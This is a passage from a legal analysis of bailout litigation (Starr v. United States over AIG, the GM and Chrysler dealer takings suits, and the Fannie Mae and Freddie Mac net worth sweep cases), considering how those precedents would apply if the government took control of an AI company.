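This rules out a kind of direct suit that was still available in 2017. The government had accepted that Starr could sue directly over the reverse stock split because the government was AIG's controlling shareholder by June 2009. It would have less reason to accept that today, at least where the complaint is about lost value and not a lost vote. If the government already controlled an AI company incorporated in Delaware and had the company issue it more shares at a low price, the claim would probably belong to the company.

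A federal court could still refuse to apply the new Delaware rule if the rule would frustrate a federal purpose, and shareholders would surely argue that it frustrates the purpose of the Takings Clause. The Federal Circuit saw no such conflict in 2017, but the Delaware rule was more generous to shareholders then.

Delaware treats some claims over a sale of control as direct, and Midpage's *Brookfield Asset Management, Inc. v. Rosson* lists a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon as an example. The first sale of control of an AI company might fall under that rule. But shareholders in such cases claim that the directors failed to get the best price, so their claim is against the directors, not the United States.

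### Judge Wallach's separate opinion

The third judge, Evan Wallach, agreed that Starr should lose but would have decided much more. He thought the Court of Federal Claims had no power to hear the illegal exaction claim, because he rejected the right to payment that Wheeler had read into the Federal Reserve Act, whose Section 13(3) does not mention damages.

Under this reasoning, the owners of a seized company could be worse off if the seizure was unlawful than if it was lawful. A lawful seizure is a taking, for which the Constitution requires payment, but the owners would get damages for an unlawful one only if a statute provided for them.

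Wallach also thought that the Federal Reserve could lawfully take the stock, because the Act let a reserve bank secure a loan to its own satisfaction and lenders often accept shares as security. That argument doesn't fit what happened, because AIG repaid the loan and did not get the stock back. He also cited a regulation that lets national banks take stock warrants as part of the price of a loan. That is closer to the AIG deal, but the regulation forbids the banks to exercise the warrants, so it gives little support for a lender taking four-fifths of the votes.

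He accepted that the trial court could hear the takings claim, because the Takings Clause requires the government to pay compensation. But he would have held that Starr lacked standing under the Constitution, because its injury was only an indirect result of AIG's and every shareholder had suffered in proportion to its holdings. He also doubted that Starr was injured if its shares would have been worthless without the rescue. The majority answered that an injury can be personal even when many people share it, and called it odd to say that dilution does not injure a shareholder.

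No other judge joined Wallach's opinion, so it binds nobody. The table shows where the rest of the case stands.

| Ruling | What became of it | Force today |
|---|---|---|
| The government's acquisition of AIG stock was an illegal exaction (2015) | The Federal Circuit vacated it | Binds no one |
| The shareholders' damages for it were zero (2015) | The Federal Circuit vacated it | Binds no one |
| The claim over the new shares belonged to AIG (2017) | The Supreme Court declined to review it | Binds the Court of Federal Claims |
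| The reverse stock split was not a scheme to avoid a vote (2015) | The Federal Circuit affirmed it | Final, but depends on AIG's facts |
| AIG's board could refuse to sue (2013) | Starr did not appeal | Final for AIG, and only persuasive elsewhere |

The ruling on the stock split was narrow. The appeals judges asked only whether Wheeler had clearly erred about the facts, and they noted that the government could have converted much of its stock without the split and that it waited more than a year after the split to convert any. The ruling that the claim belonged to the company has mattered far more, and the Federal Circuit later applied it to shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

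### The petition to the Supreme Court

Starr asked the Supreme Court in October 2017 to hear the case. It argued that the Federal Circuit should not have turned away someone with a real injury merely because the legal right belonged to another party. Judges had developed that limit themselves as a matter of prudence, and in *Lexmark* (2014) the Supreme Court had criticized refusing cases on such grounds. Starr also argued that Congress had given the Court of Federal Claims power to award money but no general power to do equity, so the court should not use an equitable doctrine to avoid awarding money. Starr did not directly argue that the Federal Circuit had misapplied the Delaware test. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, filed a brief in support.

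The government replied that Starr had not mentioned *Lexmark* in the lower court, and that the Supreme Court had expressly left the rule about other people's rights undecided. It also argued that a shareholder cannot collect on a claim that belongs to the company, whether a court calls the problem standing or says that the plaintiff has no case. Otherwise, it said, any shareholder who disliked a company's contract with the government could sue over it, even if the company was happy with it.

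The government was right that relabeling AIG's claim would not have made it Starr's. Starr needed to show that the shareholders had lost something of their own, but most of its petition was about other issues. The government's brief also gave a reason to doubt that AIG had overpaid at all. The private bankers who tried to arrange a $75 billion loan on September 15 had drafted terms with the same 79.9 percent stake, and they still decided that lending was too risky.

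The Supreme Court denied the petition on March 26, 2018, without giving reasons. A denial does not mean the justices agreed with the Federal Circuit. Starr's lawyer, David Boies, said he was disappointed and again called the treatment of AIG's shareholders unfair (ThinkAdvisor, *Greenberg's Starr Rejected by U.S. High Court on AIG Bailout*, 2018).

### Would a company under government control sue the government?

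The right to sue may belong to a company that the government is running. Starr raised this problem when it sued in November 2011. At the time, the United States owned most of AIG's voting stock. Trustees acting for the Treasury had chosen eight of the twelve directors, and the Treasury had appointed a ninth. Starr said that asking such a board to sue would be futile.

No court decided whether Starr was right about the 2011 board. Starr and AIG asked Wheeler to postpone the question, and by September 2012 the government had sold enough shares to lose its voting control. Starr then formally asked the board to sue, having agreed with AIG that it could still argue later that it had never needed to ask. Wheeler held in his *Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2013) that the agreement did not help Starr, because under settled Delaware law a shareholder who asks the board to sue gives up the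 argument that asking was pointless.

The board took the request seriously. It read 184 pages of argument from Starr and the government, and on January 9, 2013 it heard from lawyers for Starr, the Treasury and the New York Fed. Its own lawyers put Starr's chance of winning at about 20 percent. Politicians and newspapers were furious that AIG was considering a suit against the government that had rescued it, and one headline asked about charging the company with treason. The Treasury's outside lawyer warned the directors that suing could lead to another round of congressional investigations, in which they might have to testify.

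All twelve directors voted to refuse. They voted again without the three who had been on the board in September 2008, with the same result. The board cited the low chance of success, the harm to AIG's reputation, the principle that "a deal is a deal," and the possibility that AIG would have to cover the other side's costs.

Wheeler called the Treasury lawyer's statements threatening and troubling, but he found no evidence that they had changed the outcome. He dismissed the claims that Starr had brought on AIG's behalf. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court accepts a board's refusal to sue if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had some rational business purpose. They may turn down a good claim if pursuing it would do the company more harm than good. The government's control of the votes that elected AIG's directors was not enough to overcome this rule, since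 controlling shareholders usually choose directors.

AIG is therefore an imperfect test of the objection. The government had sold its last shares by the time the board voted, and an insurer has sensible reasons not to quarrel with regulators and the public. But the directors had all won their seats while the government controlled the votes. The episode suggests a government may not need to control a company to discourage it from suing. An AI company that depended on federal contracts or licenses would have similar reasons not to sue after the government gave up control.

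Starr complained to the Supreme Court that the credit agreement had made AIG promise to cover the Federal Reserve's costs if anyone challenged the deal. The government replied that Starr could have asked AIG to sue to cancel that promise, and could have gone to court if AIG refused. That option would do little for shareholders while the government still controlled the board. The government's better argument was that Starr had never appealed Wheeler's ruling on AIG's earlier refusal to sue the government.

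Shareholders of a company still under government control could also sue without first asking the board to, arguing that asking would be futile. Montgomery McCracken's *Delaware Supreme Court Announces Key Changes to Standing Doctrines* (2021) reports that the court adopted a new test for futility three days after *Brookfield*. A court now looks at each director and excuses the shareholder from asking if at least half the board benefited personally from the wrong, faces likely liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who benefited or faces likely liability. Directors whom the government could remove at will might fail the independence part of the test, but shareholders would have to show more than that the government had elected them.

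Shareholders could also ask a federal court to relax the rule against suing over another party's rights. The Supreme Court sometimes does so when the plaintiff is close to the party that holds the right and something hinders that party from protecting itself. The Federal Circuit noted in 2017 that the Supreme Court had never done this for shareholders, and that Starr had not asked for it. The argument would be much stronger for a company whose directors answer to the government than it was for AIG by 2013.

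Finally, they could wait for the government to give up control, which at AIG took about four years. But claims in the Court of Federal Claims generally expire after six years, so if the government kept control of an AI company for longer than that, the company might lose its right to sue.

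## The General Motors and Chrysler dealers: proving loss without the bailout

When Wheeler awarded zero damages in the AIG case, he relied mainly on the Federal Circuit's 2014 decision about car dealers who lost their franchises in the rescue of General Motors (GM) and Chrysler. That decision is still good law, although Wheeler's award no longer is. The dealers were not suing as shareholders, but anyone who claims that a bailout amounted to a regulatory taking must now show, as the dealers had to, that their property would have been worth something if the government had given no aid.

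### The condition on the aid

Car sales fell by more than 37 percent in the financial crisis, and in late 2008 the heads of GM and Chrysler asked Congress for emergency loans. The Treasury lent GM $13.4 billion and Chrysler $4 billion to keep them open while each wrote a plan for long-term survival. According to Judge Dyk's opinion in *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), the government rejected both plans, partly because it thought the companies had too many dealers and were closing them too slowly.

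Franchise agreements let dealers buy new cars from the manufacturer, sell them under its brand and bill it for warranty repairs. State and federal laws protected dealers from losing these agreements, but a bankrupt company can cancel contracts that both sides still have to perform. The government advised the carmakers that bankruptcy would let them shed dealers quickly. Both companies filed for bankruptcy in the spring of 2009, and the government put in another $38 billion. Chrysler cancelled 789 franchise agreements, and GM picked 1,454 dealerships to close. New companies bought most of the carmakers' operating assets, and the government received 60.8 percent of the new GM's ordinary shares.

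Dealers sued in 2010 and 2011, claiming the government had taken their franchises by making the closures a condition of the aid. The government moved to dismiss the suits before any evidence came in, so the Federal Circuit assumed the dealers' account was true.

The government first argued that the dealers had lost no property, because bankruptcy law already allowed a manufacturer to cancel these contracts when the dealers signed them. Dyk agreed that this would defeat a claim about the bankruptcy court's approval of the closures. But the dealers were complaining about the condition on the aid, which the government imposed long after they had signed. The distinction could matter to people who buy shares in an AI company after Congress has passed a law allowing the government to take control of it, because they might have bought their shares subject to that law.

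### Pressure on one company, loss to another

The government had made its deal with the carmakers, and it does not usually owe compensation to everyone who loses money when it deals with someone else. During the First World War it requisitioned a steel company's whole output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of that steel. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed the customer nothing, because the loss was only a side effect. The dealers, by contrast, alleged that the government specifically wanted dealerships closed.

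Even then, the government is liable only if the company acted as its agent or if it coerced the company rather than persuading it. Dyk ruled that the carmakers were not agents. For coercion, he looked to earlier cases about pressure on other governments. After the Second World War, the United States sold surplus military equipment in the Philippines, realized it had included some by mistake, and got the Philippine government to ban its export. A court found coercion, noting that American forces had just liberated the country and that the United States had given it $100 million of surplus property. But a court found no coercion when Congress offered the states grants if they banned cigarette sales to minors. California accepted and restricted vending machines, and a vending machine operator who lost contracts recovered nothing because the state had made its own decision.

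Dyk gave the trial court a list of things to consider about the carmakers:

- whether the government insisted on the closures
- whether the closures would have happened anyway
- whether the companies needed the government's money to survive
- whether the government had helped to cause their difficulties
- whether it had singled out the dealers.

He added that coercion alone would not prove a taking. If the government wanted the closures in order to get its loans repaid, as a private lender might, that could count against the dealers.

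So if the government made aid to an AI company conditional on cancelling a data center lease, the landlord could sue on the dealers' theory. The AI company itself would have a weaker claim. Dyk remarked that GM and Chrysler might well be barred from claiming a taking because they had signed loan agreements with the government. The AIG appeal would also be an obstacle for the AI company's shareholders if they complained that it had issued stock too cheaply.

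### The comparison the court chose

Dyk's second holding hurt the dealers more. An owner who claims a regulatory taking has to show that the government's action reduced the property's value, which requires showing what the property would have been worth without that action. The dealers had not done so. If GM and Chrysler would have collapsed without the government, Dyk wrote, the franchises "would have lost all value regardless." The dealers needed to allege either that the carmakers would have avoided bankruptcy on their own or that a bankruptcy without government money would have left the franchises with some value. He let them amend their complaints to add such an allegation.

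The dealers objected to the condition, not to the loans, but Dyk compared their position with one in which there was neither. He did not discuss whether the government would have lent the money without the condition. Evidence at the later trial suggests that it might have, at least for Chrysler. The government would have financed Chrysler outside bankruptcy if all of the company's creditors had accepted its terms, and the franchise laws would then still have protected the dealers. This does not help the dealers under Dyk's test. Wheeler made the same kind of comparison for AIG a year later, and it is open to the same objection, but Dyk's is binding precedent.

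### What the franchises were worth

The dealers amended their complaints to describe several ways they could have kept something without a bailout. In one, Auto Dealer Today reported, Chrysler would have merged with the Italian carmaker Fiat and stayed in business. In September 2015, Judge Nancy Firestone let the case go ahead in her *Opinion Denying Government's Motion to Dismiss*. Nine Chrysler dealers went to trial as representatives in spring 2019. The dealers wanted $1 billion, according to Compass Lexecon (2019), the consulting firm of the government's expert economist.

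The dealers had to prove both that the government had coerced Chrysler and that their franchises would have had value without the bailout. These were hard to prove together, because evidence that Chrysler needed the government's money to survive would support the first claim but weaken the second. The dealers argued that Chrysler had not needed the money. Their experts said the government had instead coerced Chrysler by taking over the talks with its creditors and leaving it no alternative to the government's plan.

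Firestone rejected this. Chrysler had asked for the aid, had been reducing its dealer network for years, and chose for itself which dealers to drop. Before the government rejected its plan, Chrysler had proposed cutting its dealers from 3,298 to 2,005 over four years, as the Department of Justice noted when it opposed Supreme Court review. The government had also offered Chrysler $750 million to close down in an orderly way if it preferred to go into bankruptcy alone. Firestone concluded that Chrysler had made a voluntary business decision. This is a demanding standard for coercion, because money to close down is not much of an alternative to a rescue.

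Her findings on value were stronger. By April 2009 Chrysler had about $407 million in usable cash and was spending tens of millions a day. It would have needed $12 billion to $15 billion to keep operating through even a short bankruptcy. In 2008, private lenders had provided only $12.5 billion to all bankrupt American companies combined. Chrysler's existing lenders had refused to lend more, and its debt was trading at 12 cents on the dollar.

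One of the dealers' experts named 12 companies that might have bought Chrysler. She could not say which of them had been interested in 2009, or what any of them would have paid. A former Chrysler chief executive testified that he had approached many carmakers in 2007 and that only Fiat wanted an alliance, but it did not want to put in any cash. Firestone found that none of the 12 would have bought the company.

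She therefore found that without the government's help Chrysler would have stopped making cars and sold off its assets. A bankruptcy trustee would have cancelled every franchise agreement, because each one required Chrysler to pay for warranty repairs and buy back unsold cars. The franchises would have been worth nothing, and the dealers would have had no source of Chrysler parts while they wound up their businesses, leaving them worse off than they were under the government's plan.

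The dealers' two experts based their appraisals on a different future. One assumed Chrysler would keep producing cars and its new owner would keep every dealer. She also included each dealer's land and equipment in her valuations, although nobody had taken them. The other accepted that production would stop but assumed the government would keep paying for warranty repairs. He estimated the dealers' lost profits, but compensation depends on market value, and he conceded that there was no market for the franchises.

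### What is binding and what is still open

The Federal Circuit affirmed in *Taylor & Sons, Inc. v. United States* in December 2020, in an opinion by Judge Taranto. By then the dealers had conceded that Chrysler would have liquidated without aid, which left them little to argue. The court upheld the finding that they had not proved any value, and did not decide whether the government had coerced Chrysler. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

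Dyk's 2014 opinion is the most important in this litigation for later cases because it is a published precedent. Unlike Wheeler's award, it binds the Court of Federal Claims and later panels of the Federal Circuit. Taranto's opinion is nonprecedential, and Firestone's findings are about Chrysler in 2009, so her strict view of coercion does not bind another judge, who could read Dyk's list more generously.

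The precedent is limited because Dyk was writing about regulatory takings and did not discuss illegal exactions. It is still unsettled whether Wheeler was right to use the same comparison for an illegal exaction. If the government seizes shares directly, the owners don't have to prove a loss of value to show a taking, but they may still have to prove one to be paid, since the Supreme Court has said that compensation for a net loss of zero is zero. Two of the Chrysler dealers argued on appeal that theirs was a direct taking, but did not explain why that would change what they had to prove, and Taranto applied the ordinary rule.

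The GM dealers never had a trial, so no court decided what their franchises would have been worth without the bailout. In *Colonial Chevrolet Co., Inc. v. United States* (2018), the Court of Federal Claims found enough dispute on that point to let their case continue. After the Chrysler dealers lost, most of the GM dealers dropped out or stopped responding to their lawyers. The last three gave up the regulatory claim and argued only that the government had taken their contracts directly.

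Judge Kathryn Davis of the Court of Federal Claims dismissed that claim in March 2025, in a later decision also called *Colonial Chevrolet Co., Inc. v. United States*. The government takes a contract directly only if it acquires the owner's rights under it, and GM had merely ended these contracts. The government's majority stake in the new GM did not help the dealers, because they had not alleged that GM was exercising the government's legal authority. Owners whose shares the government seized would have a much easier argument, since the government would hold the shares and could vote them.

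### Evidence that would meet the test

A claimant doesn't have to prove exactly what its property would have been worth without the bailout. Taranto described the standard as reasonable certainty, which is more than a guess. The Chrysler dealers failed because their experts described what buyers and lenders might have done, with little evidence that any buyer or lender had been willing to do it.

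The best evidence would be a firm offer, made shortly before the takeover, from a private buyer with the money to complete the purchase. A shareholder would also have to show that the price was high enough to leave something for shareholders after the company had paid its debts. Claimants may say that buyers stayed away because the government was already involved. The Chrysler dealers said this too, and Firestone found nothing to support it. Testimony from a bidder who had withdrawn for that reason would have made their argument much stronger.

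A private loan could also show that the company would have survived, but the shareholders' loss would depend on the loan's terms. Under the private loan that bankers drafted for AIG, shareholders would have kept only about a fifth of the company. A court using Dyk's comparison would have to measure their loss from that fifth, not from full ownership.

Claimants could instead show that the company would have reorganized in bankruptcy and left something for its owners. This is harder for shareholders than for dealers, because creditors come first. According to an estimate from the Chrysler trial, a liquidation would have returned at most $2.6 billion of the roughly $7 billion owed to lenders with first claim on the company's assets. The price of a company's debt is useful evidence. When it trades at 12 cents on the dollar, investors do not expect even the creditors to get their money back.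 If it trades close to its full value, the shares are probably worth something too, unless investors were already counting on a government rescue.

Shareholders of a solvent AI company that had not asked for aid could meet the test much more easily, because without the government's action the company would still have its business and its investors. A recent private investment would be good evidence of the company's value, but an old one would be weaker evidence if investors had since stopped lending to the company or buying its shares.

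The case is difficult if the government first weakened the company, perhaps by cancelling its contracts or driving away its customers, and then offered to rescue it. The shareholders would want the court to compare their position with what it would have been if the government had done neither. Dyk listed the government's part in causing the distress only as a sign of coercion. Firestone did not have to decide whether it also changes the comparison, because she found that the government had not caused Chrysler's troubles.

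## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: the rescue, the profit sweep and the failed attempt to undo it

AIG's shareholders and the car dealers objected to conditions that came with the rescue money. The main lawsuits over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac concern a change the government made in August 2012, four years after it rescued the two companies and while it was still running them. The change required the companies to pay the Treasury nearly all of their profits. Shareholders asked the courts to cancel it but failed, because the statute behind the rescue forbids courts to interfere with the agency in charge. The Supreme Court ruled this way in 2021, and its ruling still stands.

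### Private companies with a public purpose

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from banks, which can use the money to lend again. They then bundle the mortgages into securities and sell these to investors. Fannie Mae guarantees its securities, so if a homeowner misses a payment, it pays investors the missing amount. The fees it charges for this guarantee are its main source of revenue, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors.

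Congress founded Fannie Mae in 1938 as a government-owned body and turned it into a company with public shareholders in 1968. In 1970 it created Freddie Mac, whose shares the public could buy from 1989. By 2008 the two had mortgage portfolios worth $5 trillion and accounted for nearly half of the American mortgage market, according to *Perry Capital LLC v. Mnuchin*, a 2017 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Then house prices fell, and both companies came close to default. People who bought their shares knew that Congress had written the companies' charters and given them a public job, notice that investors in an AI company have not had.

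### What Congress allowed in 2008

In July 2008 Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). Its director could place Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac in conservatorship to reorganize, rehabilitate or wind up the company. As conservator, the FHFA would take over every right and power of the company and of its shareholders, officers and directors. It could run the business, sell assets and cancel some contracts. The Act directed it to do what it thought was in the best interests of the company "or the Agency," a phrase that later became very important. The Act also barred courts from taking action to "restrain or affect" the FHFA's use of its powers as conservator.

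Congress gave the Treasury power to buy stock in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until the end of 2009, on terms that protected the taxpayer. The companies' shareholders could therefore hardly repeat Starr's argument in the AIG case that the government had no authority to acquire stock.

### The Treasury's terms

The FHFA's director placed both companies in conservatorship on September 6, 2008. The next day the Treasury promised each of them up to $100 billion to keep it from defaulting, and the FHFA signed the agreements on the companies' behalf. The director told Congress that the companies could not raise capital any other way. In return, the Treasury received from each company:

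- one million senior preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which is the amount the Treasury would collect before any other shareholder if the company closed. It began at $1 billion and rose by a dollar for every dollar the company drew.
- a dividend of 10 percent a year on the liquidation preference, due in quarterly installments. A company could skip the cash payment and have the preference grow at 12 percent instead.
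- warrants to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. Fannie Mae's warrant sets a price of a thousandth of a cent per share, so the 4.7 billion new shares it covers would cost the Treasury about $47,000.
- a veto over dividends to any other shareholder.

The Treasury doubled its funding limit to $200 billion for each company in May 2009, and seven months later agreed to let the limit rise with the companies' losses through 2012. By the end of June 2012, the two companies had drawn a total of $187.5 billion.

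### How the net worth sweep worked

With the initial $1 billion for each company, the Treasury's liquidation preference came to $189.5 billion, so the 10 percent dividend was about $19 billion a year. The companies often did not have that much, so they borrowed from the Treasury to pay it. Suppose a company owes a 10 percent dividend on a preference of $100 million but has only $6 million to spare. It draws $4 million from the Treasury to pay the $10 million dividend. The draw raises the preference to $104 million and the next year's dividend to $10.4 million.

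On August 17, 2012, the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a quarterly payment of all of a company's net worth above a reserve. The reserve began at $3 billion and would shrink to zero by 2018. A company with nothing above the reserve would pay nothing. The small company with $6 million to spare would pay $6 million and borrow nothing. But if it had $50 million to spare, it would pay all $50 million, while under the old terms it would have kept nearly $40 million. It could never save the profits of a good quarter for a bad one, and no other shareholder could expect a dividend.

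The D.C. Circuit's figures for the first three years show the effect. The old dividend for 2014 is an estimate that assumes the companies borrowed nothing more.

| Year | Paid under the sweep | Due under the old dividend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $130 billion | $19 billion | $111 billion more |
| 2014 | $40 billion | About $19 billion | About $21 billion more |
| 2015 | $15.8 billion | $19 billion | $3.2 billion less |

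By the end of 2022 the companies had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old terms, according to *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (Judge Ginsburg, 2026), which upheld the shareholders' $812 million contract judgment. Nearly three-quarters of the excess came from 2013, but in 2015 the companies paid less under the sweep than they would have under the old dividend.

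Other investors' shares lost about $1.6 billion in market value on the day of the announcement. This loss was small compared with what the Treasury went on to collect, presumably because investors already expected little from shares that ranked behind the Treasury's.

### The government's reason and the shareholders' suspicion

The government said it wanted to end the circular borrowing. It had good reason to worry, because the Treasury's commitment would stop growing after 2012, and every dollar the companies then drew to pay a dividend would leave a dollar less to cover real losses. The Treasury also said the change would help wind down both companies faster, and the new terms made them shrink their own mortgage holdings by 15 percent a year instead of 10.

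Shareholders suspected that the government acted when it did because the companies were about to become very profitable. The American Action Forum's *The GSEs and the Net Worth Sweep*, a commentary that sides with the shareholders, mentions an allegation that key officials knew this. The dates give the suspicion some support. Neither company drew any money from the Treasury in the second quarter of 2012, the last full quarter before the change, and the next year they paid it $130 billion.

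The circular borrowing was a real problem, but the sweep did much more than end it. The Treasury could have taken the smaller of the old dividend and the company's surplus each quarter. Neither company would have had to borrow to pay a dividend, and the companies would have kept any earnings above $19 billion a year. They could also have used their existing right to skip the cash payment, although the Treasury's preference would then have grown by 12 percent a year and doubled in about six years.

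In the government's defense, taking the smaller amount would have meant giving up money in bad years and getting nothing for it in good ones. An official responsible for taxpayers' money could fairly ask for a share of the profits in good years. It is harder to explain why the Treasury needed all of the profits indefinitely, unless officials had decided that private shareholders should not benefit from a recovery. One speaker at the Supreme Court's hearing on the sweep summarized the shareholders' complaint as the claim that giving the net worth to the Treasury was "nationalizing the company" (quoted in Nielson, 2021).

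### *Perry Capital*: the clause that barred an injunction

In 2013 a group of hedge funds, mutual funds and insurers asked the federal district court in Washington to cancel the sweep. They argued that the FHFA and the Treasury had exceeded their powers under the 2008 Act and acted arbitrarily. Other shareholders sued for breach of contract and fiduciary duty. The district court dismissed all the claims in 2014. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the dismissal, except for some of the contract claims, which it sent back to the district court.

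The majority relied on the clause against restraining the conservator. It read the clause as applying only when the FHFA acts within its statutory authority, which a court must decide first. If the FHFA did so, the court can't order it to stop or declare its decision invalid. The majority held that the sweep was within the FHFA's authority, so the claim that the decision was arbitrary failed too.

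The clause also defeated the claims against the Treasury, which might have seemed easier to sue because its power to buy the companies' securities had expired at the end of 2009. After that, it could only hold the securities, sell them or use the rights that came with them. The district court had explained that the clause applied because an order stopping the Treasury from carrying out its side of the agreement would also restrain the FHFA.

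The fiduciary duty claims failed for a different reason. The 2008 Act had transferred the shareholders' rights to the FHFA, and the D.C. Circuit concluded that this put the FHFA in charge of the companies' claims, including any claim over the agreement the FHFA itself had signed. AIG's shareholders could at least ask a board of directors to sue on the company's behalf, but a statute that transfers shareholders' rights to an agency can remove that option.

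Judge Brown dissented, warning that the ruling would foreclose "any opportunity for meaningful judicial review" of the FHFA's actions. The majority replied that the clause only limits the orders a court can give, and that shareholders could still sue for damages, for example over a breach of contract. The majority was right about damages, and shareholders eventually won a contract claim. But they received money and the sweep stayed in place, so Brown was right that no court with the power to reverse the decision would review it.

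### *Collins v. Yellen*: the Supreme Court agrees

Another group of shareholders took the same complaint to the Supreme Court, which ruled on June 23, 2021. All nine justices joined the part of Justice Alito's opinion that rejected the argument for cancelling the sweep because it exceeded the FHFA's powers, according to the list of votes in Certpool's *Patrick J. Collins, et al. v. Janet L. Yellen*. SCOTUSblog's *Collins v. Yellen* records the vote as 7–2, but the justices divided only over a separate constitutional claim.

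The shareholders argued that the Act's goals include preserving the companies' assets and making them sound and solvent, which is hard to do when the companies hand over their surplus every quarter. A conservator normally acts in the company's interest, but the Court read the words "or the Agency" as letting the FHFA choose a course that was worse for the company if it was better for the FHFA and, by extension, for the public. That reading is generous but plausible, because another part of the Act requires the FHFA's director to act consistently with the public interest.

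The Court then asked only whether the FHFA "could have reasonably concluded" that the sweep served the public. It held that the agency could have, because the companies had repeatedly borrowed from the Treasury to pay their dividends. Under this lenient test, the shareholders' suspicions about timing could not help them much. They would have had to show that no reasonable agency could have made this choice. Showing that the FHFA had a better alternative or expected large profits was not enough.

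The shareholders did win on the constitutional claim. The 2008 Act let the president remove the FHFA's director only for cause, and the Court held that this violated the separation of powers. A lawyer defending the restriction had argued that the FHFA acts as a private party when it runs a company as conservator. The Court disagreed, in part because the agency's authority as conservator comes from a federal statute (Congressional Research Service, 2021). But the victory did not undo the sweep. According to Oyez, the Court saw no need to set aside the whole amendment and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide on a remedy for any harm the restriction had caused.

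*Collins* binds every court, but its holding is narrow. The FHFA later argued that the decision also ruled out the contract suit. Ginsburg, who had co-written the majority opinion in *Perry Capital*, rejected that argument in July 2026. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had said it was deciding only the shareholders' claim under the statute, and that nobody in *Collins* had asked for contract damages.

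If Congress passed a law like the 2008 Act for AI companies, shareholders who wanted their company back would probably fail in court as long as the agency could give a reasonable public purpose for its actions. A seizure for national security would be easier to defend than the sweep was. If a president seized a company without such a law, the government could not rely on *Collins*, because the agency's wide powers and the ban on court orders both came from the 2008 Act.

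### Eighteen years later

The conservatorship continues. Fannie Mae's directors owe their duties only to the FHFA, whose director has also chaired the company's board since March 2025. Fannie Mae earned $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Fannie Mae, 2026) but paid no dividend for that quarter to any shareholder, including the Treasury.

The companies stopped paying the Treasury in cash after later changes to the terms, and they now keep what they earn. But whenever a company's net worth rises, the Treasury's liquidation preference rises by the same amount in the following quarter. At the end of June 2026 the figures were:

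| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the Treasury since 2008 | $119.8 billion | $71.6 billion |
| Net worth | $116.5 billion | $77.8 billion |
| Treasury's liquidation preference | $234.2 billion | $146.6 billion |

If either company had closed that day and sold its assets for the value shown in its accounts, the Treasury would have taken everything and still been owed money. Further profits will not change this under the present terms, because they raise the Treasury's claim as fast as they raise the company's worth. Freddie Mac (2026) reported that it had paid the Treasury $119.7 billion in dividends, $48 billion more than it drew. Those dividends counted as a return on the Treasury's investment, not repayment, so the claim is now about twice what the company received.

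For Fannie Mae, the preference stops growing in this way once the company has met all of its capital requirements for two quarters in a row. By the strictest measure, it was $208 billion short in June. At about $4 billion a quarter, closing that gap would take roughly 13 years if the requirements stayed the same.

The government could end the arrangement sooner by giving up part of its claim or converting it into ordinary shares, but it does not seem to be in a hurry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on October 20, 2026 that he imagined the administration would tackle the companies' ownership "the next year, the year after" (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). Two days later the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, whose firm had supported the shareholders in *Perry Capital*, urged the administration to end the conservatorship by the end of 2027 (McAlinden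 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). By mid-November the push to privatize the companies had fallen apart, according to Pascus (2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*). The Treasury still holds its warrant for 79.9 percent of Fannie Mae's ordinary shares. If it used the warrant, someone who owns 1 percent of those shares today would own about 0.2 percent, and would still rank behind the Treasury's preferred stock.

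## The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac takings suits

*Collins* ended the attempt to cancel the net worth sweep, but it did not decide whether the government had to pay for it. Shareholders had been seeking payment in the Court of Federal Claims since 2013. On February 22, 2022, the Federal Circuit rejected every claim in *Fairholme Funds v. United States*, a single opinion by Judge Kathleen O'Malley that decided eight appeals. The ruling is still binding, and its most far-reaching holding is that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no property right in their own net worth that the government could take.

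The trial judge, Margaret Sweeney, had dismissed the claims that shareholders brought for themselves. She let part of one case continue, allowing Andrew Barrett, who had owned shares in both companies since September 2008, to sue on the companies' behalf. The shareholders and the government both appealed.

### The sweep as an act of the United States

The Court of Federal Claims can hear only claims against the United States. The government argued that the shareholders' claims did not qualify, because a conservator takes over the company's rights and acts as a private party. Several appeals courts had accepted that argument in other cases, including one over home foreclosures. The government said the sweep was likewise a private act, since the directors of any company may renegotiate a loan.

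O'Malley disagreed. She reasoned that the FHFA had used a power private directors do not have, the power to put its own interests and the public's ahead of the company's. To decide that it could do this, the agency had to interpret an act of Congress, and *Collins* had described that kind of interpretation as executive power. She therefore held that the sweep was an act of the United States. Her holding covered only the sweep, not everything a conservator does.

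Joseph Cacciapalle, a shareholder, also sued for breach of contract. He argued that the United States became a party to the companies' promises in his stock certificates when the FHFA took over the companies' obligations. O'Malley held that the FHFA acted in a private capacity when it took over existing contracts. The 2012 amendment therefore counted as a government act for the takings claims but a private act for the contract claim. These treatments conflict less than they seem to, because the companies had made the promises, not the United States. Cacciapalle could still pursue his contract claim against the companies and the FHFA in a district court.

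The Department of Justice still called the question debatable when it opposed Supreme Court review in 2022. It also pointed out that, by statute, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the plaintiff has another suit against the United States, based on the same facts, pending in another court. Fairholme, an investment fund, had filed a second suit in a district court one day after suing in the Court of Federal Claims, and Cacciapalle had waited 19 days. The Federal Circuit applies the bar only if the other suit came first, so it did not block either plaintiff's claims. But the Department argued that this exception has no basis in the statute's text, and the Supreme Court had cast doubt on it in 2011. Owners of a seized AI company who wanted both the company and compensation would need to file in the Court of Federal Claims first, and even that might not always protect them.

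### An overpayment by the companies

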